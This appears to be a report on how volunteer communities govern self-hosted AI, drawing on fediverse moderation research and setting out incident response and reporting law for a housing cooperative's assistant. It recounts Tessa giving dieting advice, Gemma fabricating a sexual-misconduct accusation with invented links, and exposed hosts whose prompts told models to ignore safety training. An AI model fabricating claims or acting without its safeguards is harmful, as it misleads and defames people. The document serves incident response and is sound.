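Volunteers ran online services for other people long before they could download a language model. The closest example to community-hosted AI is the fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers that exchange posts. Most of these servers, called instances, run free software such as Mastodon or Pleroma, which work much like Twitter. Because administrators make their rules and many of their decisions in public, researchers can see how many people run an instance, how quickly they act and what they do about other instances that are badly run. Nobody has a comparable record for small groups that run AI models.

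### Who governs an instance

Anyone can install Mastodon on a rented computer and become the administrator of that server. No company oversees the administrator, who writes the rules, accepts or refuses new members, removes posts, and can appoint moderators to help. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (Kiene, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes these founders as the only people who govern their servers.

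People on one instance can follow people on another, so posts travel between servers with different rules. If instance B tolerates harassment, the administrator of instance A cannot change B's rules or discipline its members. In *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) identify blocking the whole instance, which administrators call defederation, as the main tool for such cases. B's members can still talk to one another and to people on any other instance that accepts their posts.

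Administrators who have never met write similar rules. For *Federating Governance* (2026), Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong collected 28,910 rules from 6,660 Mastodon instances in August 2024. Hate speech, harassment and illegal content were the main subjects on instances of every size. An instance with ten times as many users had, on average, 34% more rules and 53% more words in them, and its rules were harder to read.

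Muralidharan and colleagues mostly compared instances of different sizes at one date, rather than tracking how rules changed as each community grew. They could recover older rules for only 60 instances, and just 11 of those changed their rules between October 2022 and January 2023, when many people were moving from Twitter to Mastodon. The sample is small and probably unusual, but it suggests that many administrators write their rules once and leave them. A cooperative could easily do the same with its system prompt unless the board sets a date for reviewing it.

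### How much one administrator can do

In *Will Admins Cope?* (2023), Anaobi, Raman and colleagues followed 1,740 Pleroma instances for ten months from December 2020. The instances had 133,800 users and 29.9 million posts. Of the instances that named their administrators, 71.6% had only one. The number of posts grew by 60.3% during the study and the number of administrators by 35.6%, but only 6.9% of instances gained an administrator.

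Two thirds of the instances used only the software's default moderation settings. Some administrators may have been happy with those, while others may not have known about the alternatives or had time to try them. Administrators who did act against another instance did so an average of 82.3 days after first contact. This delay is a rough measure of how overworked they were, because an instance may behave well for two months before giving anyone a reason to block it. The study also lasted only ten months, so it could not record longer delays.

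Instances with dedicated moderators tended to moderate more actively. Of these, 38% had taken no action against particular instances, compared with 70% of the rest. But administrators who care about moderation are presumably more likely to appoint moderators, so the appointments may not have caused the difference. The average delay was similar, at 103 days with dedicated moderators and 111 without.

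IFTAS (Independent Federated Trust and Safety), an American nonprofit that helps volunteer moderators, published more recent figures in its *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2026), which covers 184 services with about 7 million accounts. These services had roughly one moderator for every 3,500 active accounts, compared with one for every 1,200 a year earlier, although IFTAS says a different mix of services may explain some of the change.

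The survey's ratio of moderators to active accounts mostly reflects large servers, although nearly half of the respondents looked after fewer than 100 accounts. With three volunteers for 300 members, the housing cooperative would have 35 times as many volunteers per member as the surveyed services had moderators per active account. Its difficulty is that only one volunteer knows how the server works, so nobody can fix it while that person is on holiday.

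One in five moderators surveyed reported trauma or burnout, a rate unchanged since 2023. Two thirds of the teams with more than one moderator had no written agreement about who does what. The services that shared their accounts together raised $13,933 a month, against fixed costs of $21,402, and only 8% of services paid their moderators. Respondents may be unusually committed or fed up, so the exact percentages matter less than the general picture of unpaid work and unclear duties.

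Emergencies add to this work. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, describes how a flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, forced administrators to make urgent repairs that October. Bonn.social, a German instance, temporarily shut down. On another instance, TechHub, many hijacked accounts were sending spam, and moderators could not simply ban them because they belonged to real members. A server that runs a language model depends on the same kind of software, and somebody has to notice when it needs an urgent update.

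### What happened when Gab arrived

Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, finished moving to Mastodon's software on 4 July 2019, according to Free Speech Project's *Google blocks social-media app Gab from Play Store, citing hate speech*. Google and Apple had banned Gab's app from their stores, but after the move people could reach Gab through any existing Mastodon app.

Mastodon's founder opposed Gab but could not refuse it the software, because the licence allows anyone to use the code if they keep the same licence and publish their changes (Rochko, 2019, *Gab switches to Mastodon's code*). The project could still choose whom to associate with. It blocked Gab from mastodon.social, the server it runs, and its website by then promoted only servers committed to opposing racism, sexism, homophobia and transphobia. Many administrators of other servers separately decided to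 block Gab too.

App developers disagreed about whether they should block instances. Techdirt's *Gab, Mastodon And The Challenges Of Content Moderation* (2019) quotes the creator of the app Mast, who blocked Gab at users' request. The developer of another app, Fedilab, lifted an earlier block and wrote that blocking instances was not an app developer's role.

Gab was an easy case because it was notorious. In the later Pleroma data, administrators took an average of 19 days to act against gab.com, but 98.4 days to act against neckbeard.xyz, a controversial but less well-known instance. Volunteer networks seem to respond faster to well-known problems than to obscure ones. Few people would hear about a badly configured chatbot at a housing cooperative, so the response to it might also be slow.

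Blocking did not shut Gab down or make it a more careful host. Gab had a data breach in early 2021, which Rochko thinks probably resulted from its own changes to the code and its failure to add Mastodon's security fixes. Mastodon's lawyers wrote to Gab that October because it had stopped publishing its current code, and Gab updated the published version the same day. Mastodon could use the licence to make Gab publish its code, but not to change how Gab treated people. Developers of open-weight models are in much the same position after release, and a host that has fine-tuned an old version can miss later fixes, as Gab did.

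In a similar case in November 2026, the FBI seized the domain of a Mastodon server that hosted explicit and possibly illegal content. IFTAS's *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026) reports that 92.6% of the services IFTAS monitors were already blocking the server. Most people on the network would therefore never have seen its posts, but the server stayed up until the FBI acted.

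Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024) provide the best test of defederation's effects in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*. They compared accounts affected by a block with similar accounts that were not. Activity fell among affected accounts on the blocked servers but not on the servers that did the blocking. They found no effect on how toxic either side's posts were, so there is little sign that defederation improves behaviour.

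### Sharing the work of blocking

No administrator can investigate thousands of servers alone, so many copy one another's decisions. In IFTAS's survey, 58% of respondents used blocklists, up from 50% a year earlier. Several groups publish lists for others to use. One of these lists, Seirdy's Tier-0, includes only servers that appear on at least 15 of 27 other lists, which its maintainer follows but does not name.

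Zhang and colleagues found that few administrators explain their blocks. Of 1,807 Mastodon instances with at least ten active users, 364 published a blocklist, and only 169 of these gave reasons. Instances with 1,000 or more users were the most likely to publish a blocklist (45%), and those with 10 to 24 were the least likely (14%). Administrators cited spam most often, followed by harassment. Users of a small server may therefore be unable to find out why a friend's posts have disappeared.

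Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 people with experience of Mastodon moderation, who disagreed about how readily to block. One server owner compared a good instance to New York, where people meet all kinds of people as soon as they step outside. Another interviewee feared that hostile groups could get innocent people banned by mass-reporting them, as already happens to queer people on other networks. Two wanted to block mastodon.social for poor moderation, but that would have cut their members off from a huge number of people. Shared blocklists save work but pass on their maintainers' mistakes, and the maintainers of several lists admit to a bias towards English-language or Western sources.

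Administrators could also share what they learn about individual posts. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called FedMod on 219,577 posts from 50 Mastodon instances. Each instance trains a small language model on 128 posts labelled as harmful or harmless. It then looks for similar instances and exchanges model weights with them, without sending its labelled posts. After several rounds, each instance has a filter that has learned from those instances' examples as well as its own.

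Zia and colleagues scored the filters on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to harmful and harmless posts. Since 7.48% of the posts were harmful, a filter that labelled every post harmless would score about 0.48. Filters trained alone averaged 0.63, and those that shared averaged 0.71. This is a real improvement, but all the labels came from Google's Perspective program rather than from administrators, so every instance had the same definition of harm. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels, the scores of filters trained alone fell by about an eighth. Real administrators disagree, so sharing might help them less.

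A group of housing cooperatives could try something similar with a guard model by exchanging LoRA files trained on answers that their administrators had marked. They would first have to agree on what counts as a bad answer about eviction, which depends on each cooperative's rulebook.

### What a scan found that moderators had missed

In *Child Safety on Federated Social Media* (2023), Thiel and DiResta of Stanford University checked public posts on large fediverse servers against databases of known child abuse images. The databases store a kind of fingerprint of each image, so a program can recognise a copy without anyone looking at it. They sampled about 325,000 posts from the 25 largest servers they could access, according to We Distribute's *Digesting the “Child Safety on Federated Social Media” Report*.

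Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing Child Exploitation on Federated Social Media* reports 112 matches for known child sexual abuse material in two days, and nearly 2,000 posts using the 20 hashtags most often linked to trading it. Most of the matches were on one Japanese server, but copies had spread to others. The result is therefore weak evidence about a typical server, but stronger evidence that such material can reach a server whose administrator has never seen it and would not have allowed it.

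IFTAS later ran its own scanning service for 26 weeks on eight instances that had volunteered. IFTAS's *Content Classification System Post Mortem* (2025) reports that the service covered 3.9 million posts with 1.86 million images and other media files. IFTAS reported 80 of those files, all showing real victims, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit.

Stanford's rate per post was about 17 times higher than IFTAS's. This is unsurprising because Stanford's sample included a server with an unusually bad problem, while administrators who volunteer for scanning probably run better servers than most. IFTAS still found some material on the volunteers' servers.

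Some of it would have been very hard to find without scanning. Moderators normally learn about a bad post when somebody reports it, but people who trade illegal images in private messages have no reason to report one another. A small host that relies on complaints will therefore miss what the people involved want to hide. IFTAS also knew of cases where people had uploaded such images to traumatise moderators or to get the server into trouble with the police.

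### When a shared service runs out of money

IFTAS offered the scanning service because moderators had repeatedly named it as their greatest need, but it could not afford to continue. IFTAS's *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work* put its budget for 2025 and 2026 at $1.2 million, including scanning. IFTAS had applied for $300,000 in grants and had no committed funding to sustain its services. Much of the cost was for lawyers and for people to review the images, work that a small instance could not easily do for itself.

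IFTAS closed five services that March, including the scanning service (IFTAS, 2025). It closed its forum for moderators in October, as it had announced. Other organisations have since filled some of the gaps.

| What IFTAS closed | What a small instance can use now |
|---|---|
| Scanning for known child abuse images | Cloudflare's free scanning, for its customers, or Image Intercept, a tool from the Internet Watch Foundation |
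| FediCheck, which applied shared blocklists automatically | Blocklist files that IFTAS still publishes, or other services such as FIRES and Pelago |
| Forum for moderators | An archive of the forum's guidance, and IFTAS's group chats on Signal |
| Digital safety help for moderators facing harassment | No obvious replacement |
| A practice server for moderators | No obvious replacement |
| A labelling service for Bluesky | Other labelling services on that network |

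Image Intercept, developed by a British charity, blocks known child sexual abuse images before a server stores them. IFTAS's *IWF Offers Fediverse a Way to Block CSAM* (2025) describes it as a tool for services with limited technical resources. Mastodon (2026) is also developing a reference system for automated content detection, with money from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. Automated detection would suit small hosts better if it were part of the software they already run, because each administrator would have less to install.

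The remaining help is fragile. According to its survey report, IFTAS had one full-time member of staff, who was unpaid. In July 2026, IFTAS (2026) warned administrators that one of its automated blocklist feeds was broken and that they should stop using it at once. Its website still offers shared blocklists and security alerts, and IFTAS has lately been tracking spammers who use AI agents to create accounts in bulk.

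Organisations with a budget can now pay someone else to do the work. An earlier issue of *Fediverse Report* describes how Mastodon began selling hosting, with optional moderation, to organisations that want an instance but cannot manage one. Its first customers included three government agencies. A charity that runs on donations is less likely to be able to afford the service.

When many small groups rely on one shared service that none of them pays for, they can lose it through no fault of their own. The volunteers who used IFTAS's scanner lost it within months and had to find a substitute. A shared body that tested AI models for cooperatives would face the same problem, so it should probably have several years of funding before anyone relies on it.

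### A seized backup

In May 2023, the FBI raided the home of an administrator of Kolektiva, a Mastodon instance with thousands of users, many of them activists. The investigation concerned a local protest and was unrelated to the server. Agents took all the administrator's electronics, including a backup of Kolektiva's database that was unencrypted because the administrator had been fixing a fault at the time.

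According to EFF, an American digital rights group, the database held email addresses, scrambled passwords, recent IP addresses, posts and private messages, including messages that people on other instances had sent to Kolektiva's members. Kolektiva told its users on 30 June, about six weeks after the raid. Even if the administrators had needed time to work out what the FBI had taken, EFF thought this was too slow because users could not protect themselves until they knew.

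The same thing could happen to the housing cooperative. If a volunteer copies the chat logs to a laptop to find out why the assistant gives bad answers, a burglary or a police search could expose every tenant who has asked it about debt. Those logs might be more sensitive than most social media posts, since people tell a chatbot things they would not publish. The fine-tuning data is a second copy of the tenants' letters, and volunteers may forget they still have it.

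EFF advises instances to collect little data, delete it soon, limit who can open the database, and promise users prompt notice if the authorities obtain their data. This advice applies almost unchanged to a model host, but deleting logs soon is difficult because the cooperative also needs them to explain a wrong answer. A reasonable compromise might be to keep conversations for a month, and longer only if somebody has complained about them.

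### Communities on a company's servers

Reddit also relies on volunteer moderators, but the company owns the servers. Each forum, or subreddit, has a founder who appoints moderators and sets local rules. Reddit supplies the moderators' tools, including a program that enforces rules automatically. It also sets site-wide rules and can remove moderators or close a subreddit. In 2023, thousands of subreddits went private to protest new charges for access to Reddit's data, and the company told moderators to reopen them or be replaced.

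Reddit's moderators have less control than Mastodon administrators, but also less to maintain. They don't pay for the server, repair it or keep backups of the database. A group that writes a system prompt for a commercial model is in a similar position. The company keeps the system running, but it can change the model or cut off the group.

Blacksky is somewhere between the two. It is a community for Black users on the network built by the American company Bluesky. The network uses an open protocol, a set of technical rules that lets other people's servers join. The technologist Rudy Fraser started Blacksky in 2023 with a feed of posts by Black users. It has since added its own servers for members' accounts and its own moderators, who label or hide racist abuse for people who choose its moderation service.

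Blacksky has built more of its own infrastructure than most communities on the wider network, but its independence has limits. FediDay's *Safety as Public Infrastructure?* (2026), the outline of a conference session held in Berlin that September, describes critical moderation functions on that network as still dependent on Bluesky's infrastructure. Blacksky's members also talk to people whose accounts Bluesky hosts, and Bluesky decides which of those accounts to remove.

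| Community | Who runs the servers | Who can overrule the community |
|---|---|---|
| Subreddit | Reddit | Reddit |
| Blacksky | Blacksky and Bluesky | Bluesky, for the accounts and services it runs |
| Mastodon instance | The administrator, often on a rented machine | No one on the network, though the hosting company or a court can shut it down |
| Cooperative with a commercial model | The model's developer | The developer |
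| Cooperative with an open-weight model | The cooperative, often on a rented machine | As for a Mastodon instance |

The option in the last row gives the cooperative the most control and the most work. If its members mainly want a say over how the assistant talks to them, the option in the fourth row might be enough. Running the model themselves makes more sense if they are worried about where tenants' questions go, or about losing the model.

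### How far the comparison goes

Small AI hosts, like small social network instances, usually depend on one or two people who know the system. Both let a local group set rules but rely on software, blocklists or models that strangers maintain. The Pleroma figures also suggest that defaults matter a great deal. Nobody has yet measured how many AI hosts keep the developer's recommended system prompt, but if two thirds did, the developer would in practice be choosing the values of most communities that believed they were running their own AI.

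In some ways, an AI host has less to do than a fediverse moderator. Fediverse moderators now want help with spam more than with any other problem, and much of their work is dealing with strangers on other servers. The housing assistant receives questions only from tenants and does not have to exchange anything with thousands of other machines.

The biggest difference between hosting a social network and hosting an AI assistant is who writes the words. When a member of an instance posts a racist joke, the administrator can delete it and suspend the member. If the assistant tells a tenant that the cooperative never acts on six months' arrears, there is no author to suspend. The cooperative chose the model, the training data and the prompt, so it is much closer to having made the statement itself. Many legal systems treat a person's own statements differently from statements they only host.

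The remedy also differs, because deleting a post deals only with that post, while a fault in the assistant may give every tenant who asks the same wrong answer. But one correction to the prompt or the rulebook may fix all of those answers at once, whereas a moderator cannot change how everyone behaves with a single correction.

The comparison is weaker still because conversations with an assistant are private. On the fediverse, much of the supervision comes from people who happen to see a bad post and report it. Only the tenant who asked sees the assistant's answer, and she is poorly placed to notice a mistake because she asked without knowing the rules. The closest equivalent on the fediverse is the private message, where IFTAS found that moderators had the least chance of discovering abuse.

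Other communities also influence how an instance behaves. Kiene and colleagues interviewed 40 leaders of subreddits, fan wikis and fediverse servers, and found that communities adopt rules partly to look legitimate to one another. Other instances may block one that has no rule against hate speech. Other communities can't see a cooperative's system prompt unless the cooperative publishes it, and even then it is hard to say who would read it.

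Defederation has no direct equivalent among AI hosts because they do not exchange answers. If one cooperative's assistant discriminates against applicants, another cooperative has nothing to block. It could refuse to share LoRA files with the first, and Hugging Face could remove a dangerous file, but neither step would stop a server that already had a copy. The cloud company renting out the machine could switch it off, but it would first have to learn that something was wrong.

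A shared blocklist of faulty models is more practical. Volunteers could publish a list of derivatives that had failed a safety test, with the test questions and the failed answers. Checking it before downloading anything would help some groups avoid a faulty model. The list would not help with a fault that a cooperative's own volunteer had introduced, which only the cooperative and its tenants could find.

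## Noticing, containing and reporting incidents

When a cooperative finds a fault in its own assistant, it has to stop further harm, work out the cause and decide whom to tell. The OECD calls an event an AI incident if the development or use of an AI system results in actual harm, and an AI hazard if it could, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). So a wrong answer about eviction is a hazard until a tenant acts on it. A small host should probably treat the two alike, because it rarely knows which tenants have acted on a wrong answer.

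### From the first complaint to the retest

In the housing cooperative, the administrator is the person most likely to notice a wrong answer, because they will see the missed payment or get the puzzling phone call that results, though this can take weeks. A large company can pay people to read samples of conversations. The administrator could instead put a few of the 30 test questions to the live assistant every month, which would take about ten minutes.

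The next step is to stop the assistant from answering. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in AI agents (AI systems that can operate other software), recommends revoking the system's credentials and blocking its outgoing connections. An assistant that only answers questions needs less, since taking down its web page stops it and leaves the files on the server untouched. Small hosts often have no one who can do this on a weekday morning. The administrator needs a switch that works without the server password, and should test it once or twice a year.

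Nobody yet knows why the model gave the answer, so it may not follow a new line in the system prompt saying "never say this". Adding that line would keep the service running, but it would also change the evidence. Before changing anything, a volunteer should copy the system prompt, the LoRA file, the rulebook as it stood, the sampling settings and the exact version of the original weights. *SoK* adds the conversation and any documents the search had supplied.

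The conversation is the hardest item to keep. If the cooperative deletes logs after a month to protect tenants' privacy, the record may be gone before anyone notices the arrears. To ease this conflict, the page could offer a button that saves the conversation to the tenant's own device. Each answer would carry a version number, and the cooperative would keep a dated copy of each version for a year, so a tenant's screenshot would be enough to identify the setup that produced the answer.

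With that setup restored, the volunteers can look for the faulty layer by asking the same question repeatedly and removing one component at a time: the LoRA file, the document search, the system prompt. They need many attempts because the software picks words partly at random. If the wrong answer appears with probability p each time, then over n attempts

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

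A fault that appears one time in 20 has a 64% chance of showing up in 20 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. A volunteer who asks once and gets a sensible reply therefore has very little evidence that the tenant misread the screen. Faults in two layers can also combine, for instance when the original model tends to agree with upset people and the search fails to find the page that would correct it.

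A small host can tell the people affected more easily than a large one can, because it can write to every member. The cooperative can send a letter to all 300 members instead of searching its logs for everyone who received the wrong answer. A search would mean reading private questions, and would miss any that the cooperative had already deleted.

The developer needs to hear about the fault only if it persists in the original weights. *SoK* recommends coordinating with a model's maintainers when an incident exposes an unknown vulnerability, but a volunteer may have downloaded a quantised copy from a stranger and have no contact at the company that trained the model. A developer that releases new weights every six months, as the Apertus team now aims to do, could fix a reported fault in the next release, but the host has to work around it until then.

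After the repair, the volunteers should add the question that caused the incident to the permanent test set, in several wordings, and ask it another 60 times. No wrong answers in 60 would be decent evidence that the fault now appears less than one time in 20, though the board might want several hundred attempts for advice that could lead to someone losing their home.

### Tessa and the upgrade its charity did not expect

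In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had to withdraw a chatbot called Tessa because it gave dieting advice. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the fullest account. A team co-led by the clinical psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft had built Tessa with funding from NEDA. The version they tested could only choose from replies they had written in advance, because they thought generative AI was not ready for people with eating disorders. Cass, a company that makes mental health chatbots, ran Tessa for free.

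Cass upgraded its systems in 2022 and added a question-and-answer feature that could compose new replies. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had never told the charity about this and that NEDA would not have approved it. In a statement to Cheddar's *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, NEDA said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. Neither side's public account quotes the contract, so it is hard to say who was right. Even if Rauws was right, a charity cannot tell from a clause permitting upgrades that its chatbot has started writing its own answers.

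Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa in late May 2023 after hearing that NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting the chatbot. Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell pointed out that this advice might sound harmless to most people. She sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa down in less than 24 hours.

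That was a quick response, but it was not the first warning.

| When | Problem | Cass's explanation | The other side's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Tessa told the head of another eating disorders charity to avoid "unhealthy" snacks | The text was prewritten, not generated | Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team wrote it |
| Early 2023 | An answer fell outside NEDA's guidelines | The new feature generated it, and Cass fixed it after NEDA reported it | Thompson did not know which event Rauws meant |
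| May 2023 | Tessa gave Maxwell weight-loss advice | The upgrade was part of the contract | Cass had changed Tessa without approval |

If Rauws's account of early 2023 is correct, someone at NEDA had already seen a generated answer, perhaps without realising that Tessa was supposed to give only scripted ones. Each complaint led to a fix for that particular answer. Nobody seems to have asked how a chatbot with a fixed script could have said it, a question that would have uncovered the upgrade.

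Rauws declined to describe the early 2023 event because Cass's privacy policy required the user's permission. That may have been a proper reason, but it left outsiders unable to check the story. Gizmodo reported Maxwell as saying that nobody outside could tell how many of Tessa's 2,500 or so users had received similar advice. A host that promises privacy should decide in advance what it can publish after an incident without identifying anyone, such as the date, the type of fault and the number of people affected.

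NEDA's decision to close its helpline made the withdrawal of its chatbot, Tessa, harder on users. Fortune (2023) reported that Tessa was due to replace the helpline's staff entirely on 1 June, two days after NEDA took the chatbot down. NEDA still had a screening tool and other resources, and it later said it never meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection. But a host can switch off an assistant much more readily if people have somewhere else to go. This is a reason for the housing cooperative to keep the administrator's phone hours, however good the assistant becomes.

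A cooperative that hosts its own model weights avoids the kind of surprise Cass had, because no supplier can alter the files on its server. But a volunteer could cause the same problem by installing an update without telling the board.

### Google withdrew Gemma from one website

Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, was also available in autumn 2025 in AI Studio, a Google website for software developers. The OECD's *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025) reports that Gemma falsely accused US senator Marsha Blackburn of sexual misconduct. *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), from the senator's office, adds that Gemma made up links to news articles to support the claim.

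After Blackburn complained, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio at the start of November. In a post quoted by Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*, Google said it had seen non-developers asking the model factual questions, a use it had never intended. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that developers could still reach Gemma through Google's API, which lets other programs connect to the model. Copies that people had already downloaded kept working.

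The removal did some good. Within days, Google cut off people who type questions into a website, who are more likely to believe a false answer than a programmer testing a model. But the removal only changed who could easily ask the question on Google's site, and did not change the weights. In her follow-up letter, Blackburn (2025) wrote that Google had called such errors unavoidable in all language models and considered the removal sufficient. She disagreed, and said more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. That is probably the number of downloads, and one person or automated program can download a model many times, so the number of people may be far smaller, but even a small fraction of 200 million would be more hosts than Google could trace.

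A charity running Gemma on its own server would most likely have learned of the problem from the news, if at all. It could then have told its assistant not to discuss named individuals, or limited it to answering from the charity's own documents. Google could not have made either change for it. When a developer withdraws a model that people have already downloaded, the withdrawal serves mainly as a warning, and somebody has to make sure it reaches the hosts.

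### Self-hosted models that strangers can reach

Some hosts may not know that their model is open to the public. By default, Ollama, the program that Hypha uses, accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for computers running Ollama with Censys, which maps the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in 2026, reports 175,108 computers in 130 countries where Ollama was open to the internet.

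That total covers 293 days of scanning, so it is much higher than the number open at any one time. The scan detected 36% of the hosts only once. About 23,000 hosts appeared in more than 100 observations each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, a separate count from a single day in September 2025, found about 21,100. Roughly 20,000 is therefore a better estimate of how many were reachable on a typical day. If the larger total relied on internet addresses, it may also count some machines twice, because the addresses of home connections change from time to time.

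Neither count shows how many hosts lacked protection. SentinelLABS says the persistent hosts often lacked authentication, meaning any check on who is asking, but gives no number. Its researchers could read a list of capabilities from many hosts and the system prompt from some, which suggests that many would answer anyone. They found at least 201 hosts, about one in 870, whose prompts instructed the model to ignore its safety training. They could see only some prompts, so the true number may be higher. The people running those hosts had apparently removed the safeguards on purpose, which is a different problem from leaving out authentication by mistake.

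The typical exposed host is much like the housing cooperative's. Models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size, and 72% of the copies, quantised or not, used four bits per weight. Gemma 2 was the third most common model family, so some of the copies that Google can't control were probably also open to strangers. Nearly half of the hosts advertised that their models could call other programs, which makes exposure more dangerous if those programs can open an organisation's files.

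If the cooperative's model server were exposed, a stranger could send it questions without going through the web page. This would bypass the login, system prompt, guard model and logs if the web page's software handles them all. The cooperative should keep Ollama's default setting, let only its own web program connect to the model, and ask someone outside the office to check that they can't reach the model server.

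Someone who spots an open server may have no way to warn its owner. SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network for 19% of hosts, and many of the rest were on home or telephone company networks, where the IP address reveals little about who is responsible. A warning would be much more likely to reach a cooperative that lists a contact address on its website and keeps an up-to-date one with the company that rents it the server.

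### Which reporting rules apply to a small host

The most relevant reporting duty for a small European host comes from the General Data Protection Regulation. An organisation that suffers a personal data breach must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An exposed server that let strangers read tenants' letters would probably count as such a breach, but a wrong answer about rent does not.

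The EU AI Act has its own reporting duty in *Article 73*, which applies to providers of high-risk systems, including those for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement of people's rights or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings. The European Commission's draft counts changing log files as such an alteration, so a provider should pause any automatic log deletion as soon as it suspects a serious incident.

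A deployer, which uses a system under its own authority, has to inform the provider about an incident, and the draft gives it 24 hours to do so. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. The European Commission consulted on this draft until November 2025, so the final wording may differ. A cooperative that assembled its own assistant might well be the provider, and would then have nobody to pass the report to.

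For now, little of this affects small hosts. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that define high-risk systems of this type, and the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except for systems that public authorities use.

An assistant that explains a rulebook is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even if it did, one tenant falling into arrears would probably not be a serious incident. The Commission's draft covers indirect harm, such as harm caused when a doctor acts on a faulty scan analysis. But it counts infringements of fundamental rights only when they are significant and large-scale, and property damage mainly when the property becomes unusable. A model that rejected housing applicants because of their ethnicity, or whose advice led to serious illness, would come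 much closer to the Commission's examples.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, notes that such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Small hosts might report more readily if they had the same assurance.

California's law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, a word or piece of a word. If the cooperative's volunteer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on a million tokens, that comes to

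6 × 8,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 4.8 × 10¹⁶

or about two billion times too few. The law also sets a high bar for harm. A critical safety incident involves, for example, a model out of control that injures someone, or a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. Developers have 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

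New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both states also let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* already has an online form for this. A volunteer who found that an open-weight model gave expert help with a biological attack could report it to the state, but a wrong answer about rent would not qualify.

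Hosts will learn little in return. Johnson (2025) reports that California's yearly summary of incidents, which starts in 2027, will be anonymised, so it will not reveal which models failed. That may encourage developers to report frankly, but a charity choosing a model needs to know which ones have failed. A shared list of faulty models, like the fediverse's blocklists, would be more useful to it.

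Public incident databases do give names. The OECD's monitor has an entry for the Gemma case, with a short AI-written summary based on press coverage. A misled tenant would probably never appear in it, since no newspaper would write about her. The separate AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, so the cooperative could describe the incident there without naming the tenant. These databases help people who study patterns of harm, but they don't ensure that the developer, or another host with the same model, hears about a fault.

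In 2025, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, programmes at developers to receive the reports, and legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith. They also proposed a centre that would pass each report to everyone whose systems might share the flaw. The centre would help small hosts most, because the same weights may run on thousands of servers. But it would still have to find those hosts, and many have never registered with anyone.

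| Route | Who must report | Time limit | The housing cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Any organisation responsible for the data | 72 hours in most cases | Must report a personal data breach that puts people at risk |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, with deployers informing them | 15, 10 or 2 days | Probably outside, and in any case not before December 2027 |
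| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | Without undue delay | Outside |
| California | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Outside the duty, but may report a critical safety incident |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Outside the duty, but may report a critical safety incident |
| AI Incident Database | Nobody | None | May report anything |
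| The model's developer | No general duty on a small host | None | May report, and should if the original weights are at fault |

### A timeline for the housing cooperative

Suppose a tenant with damp walls asks the assistant whether she can hold back her rent until the cooperative repairs them. The assistant tells her this is safe, but under the cooperative's rules she could face eviction proceedings. The cooperative deletes its logs after a month. Day 0 is the day the administrator learns of the wrong answer.

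| When | What happens | Who does it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days earlier | The tenant gets the wrong answer and saves a screenshot | Tenant | Without the screenshot, there would later be no record |
| Day 0, morning | She answers a reminder about her rent by sending the screenshot | Tenant | The administrator assumes she is making excuses |
| Within an hour | The chat page gives way to a notice with the office phone number | Administrator | Only one volunteer has the password, and he is at work |
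| Day 0, afternoon | The cooperative tells her in writing that the answer was wrong, and suspends action on the arrears | Administrator and chair | The chair waits for legal advice while the debt grows |
| Day 0, evening | Automatic deletion stops, and a volunteer makes an encrypted copy of the remaining logs and the whole setup | Volunteer | Somebody has already "fixed" the prompt |
| Day 1 | All 300 members get a letter correcting the advice | Administrator | The letter is so cautious that nobody understands it |
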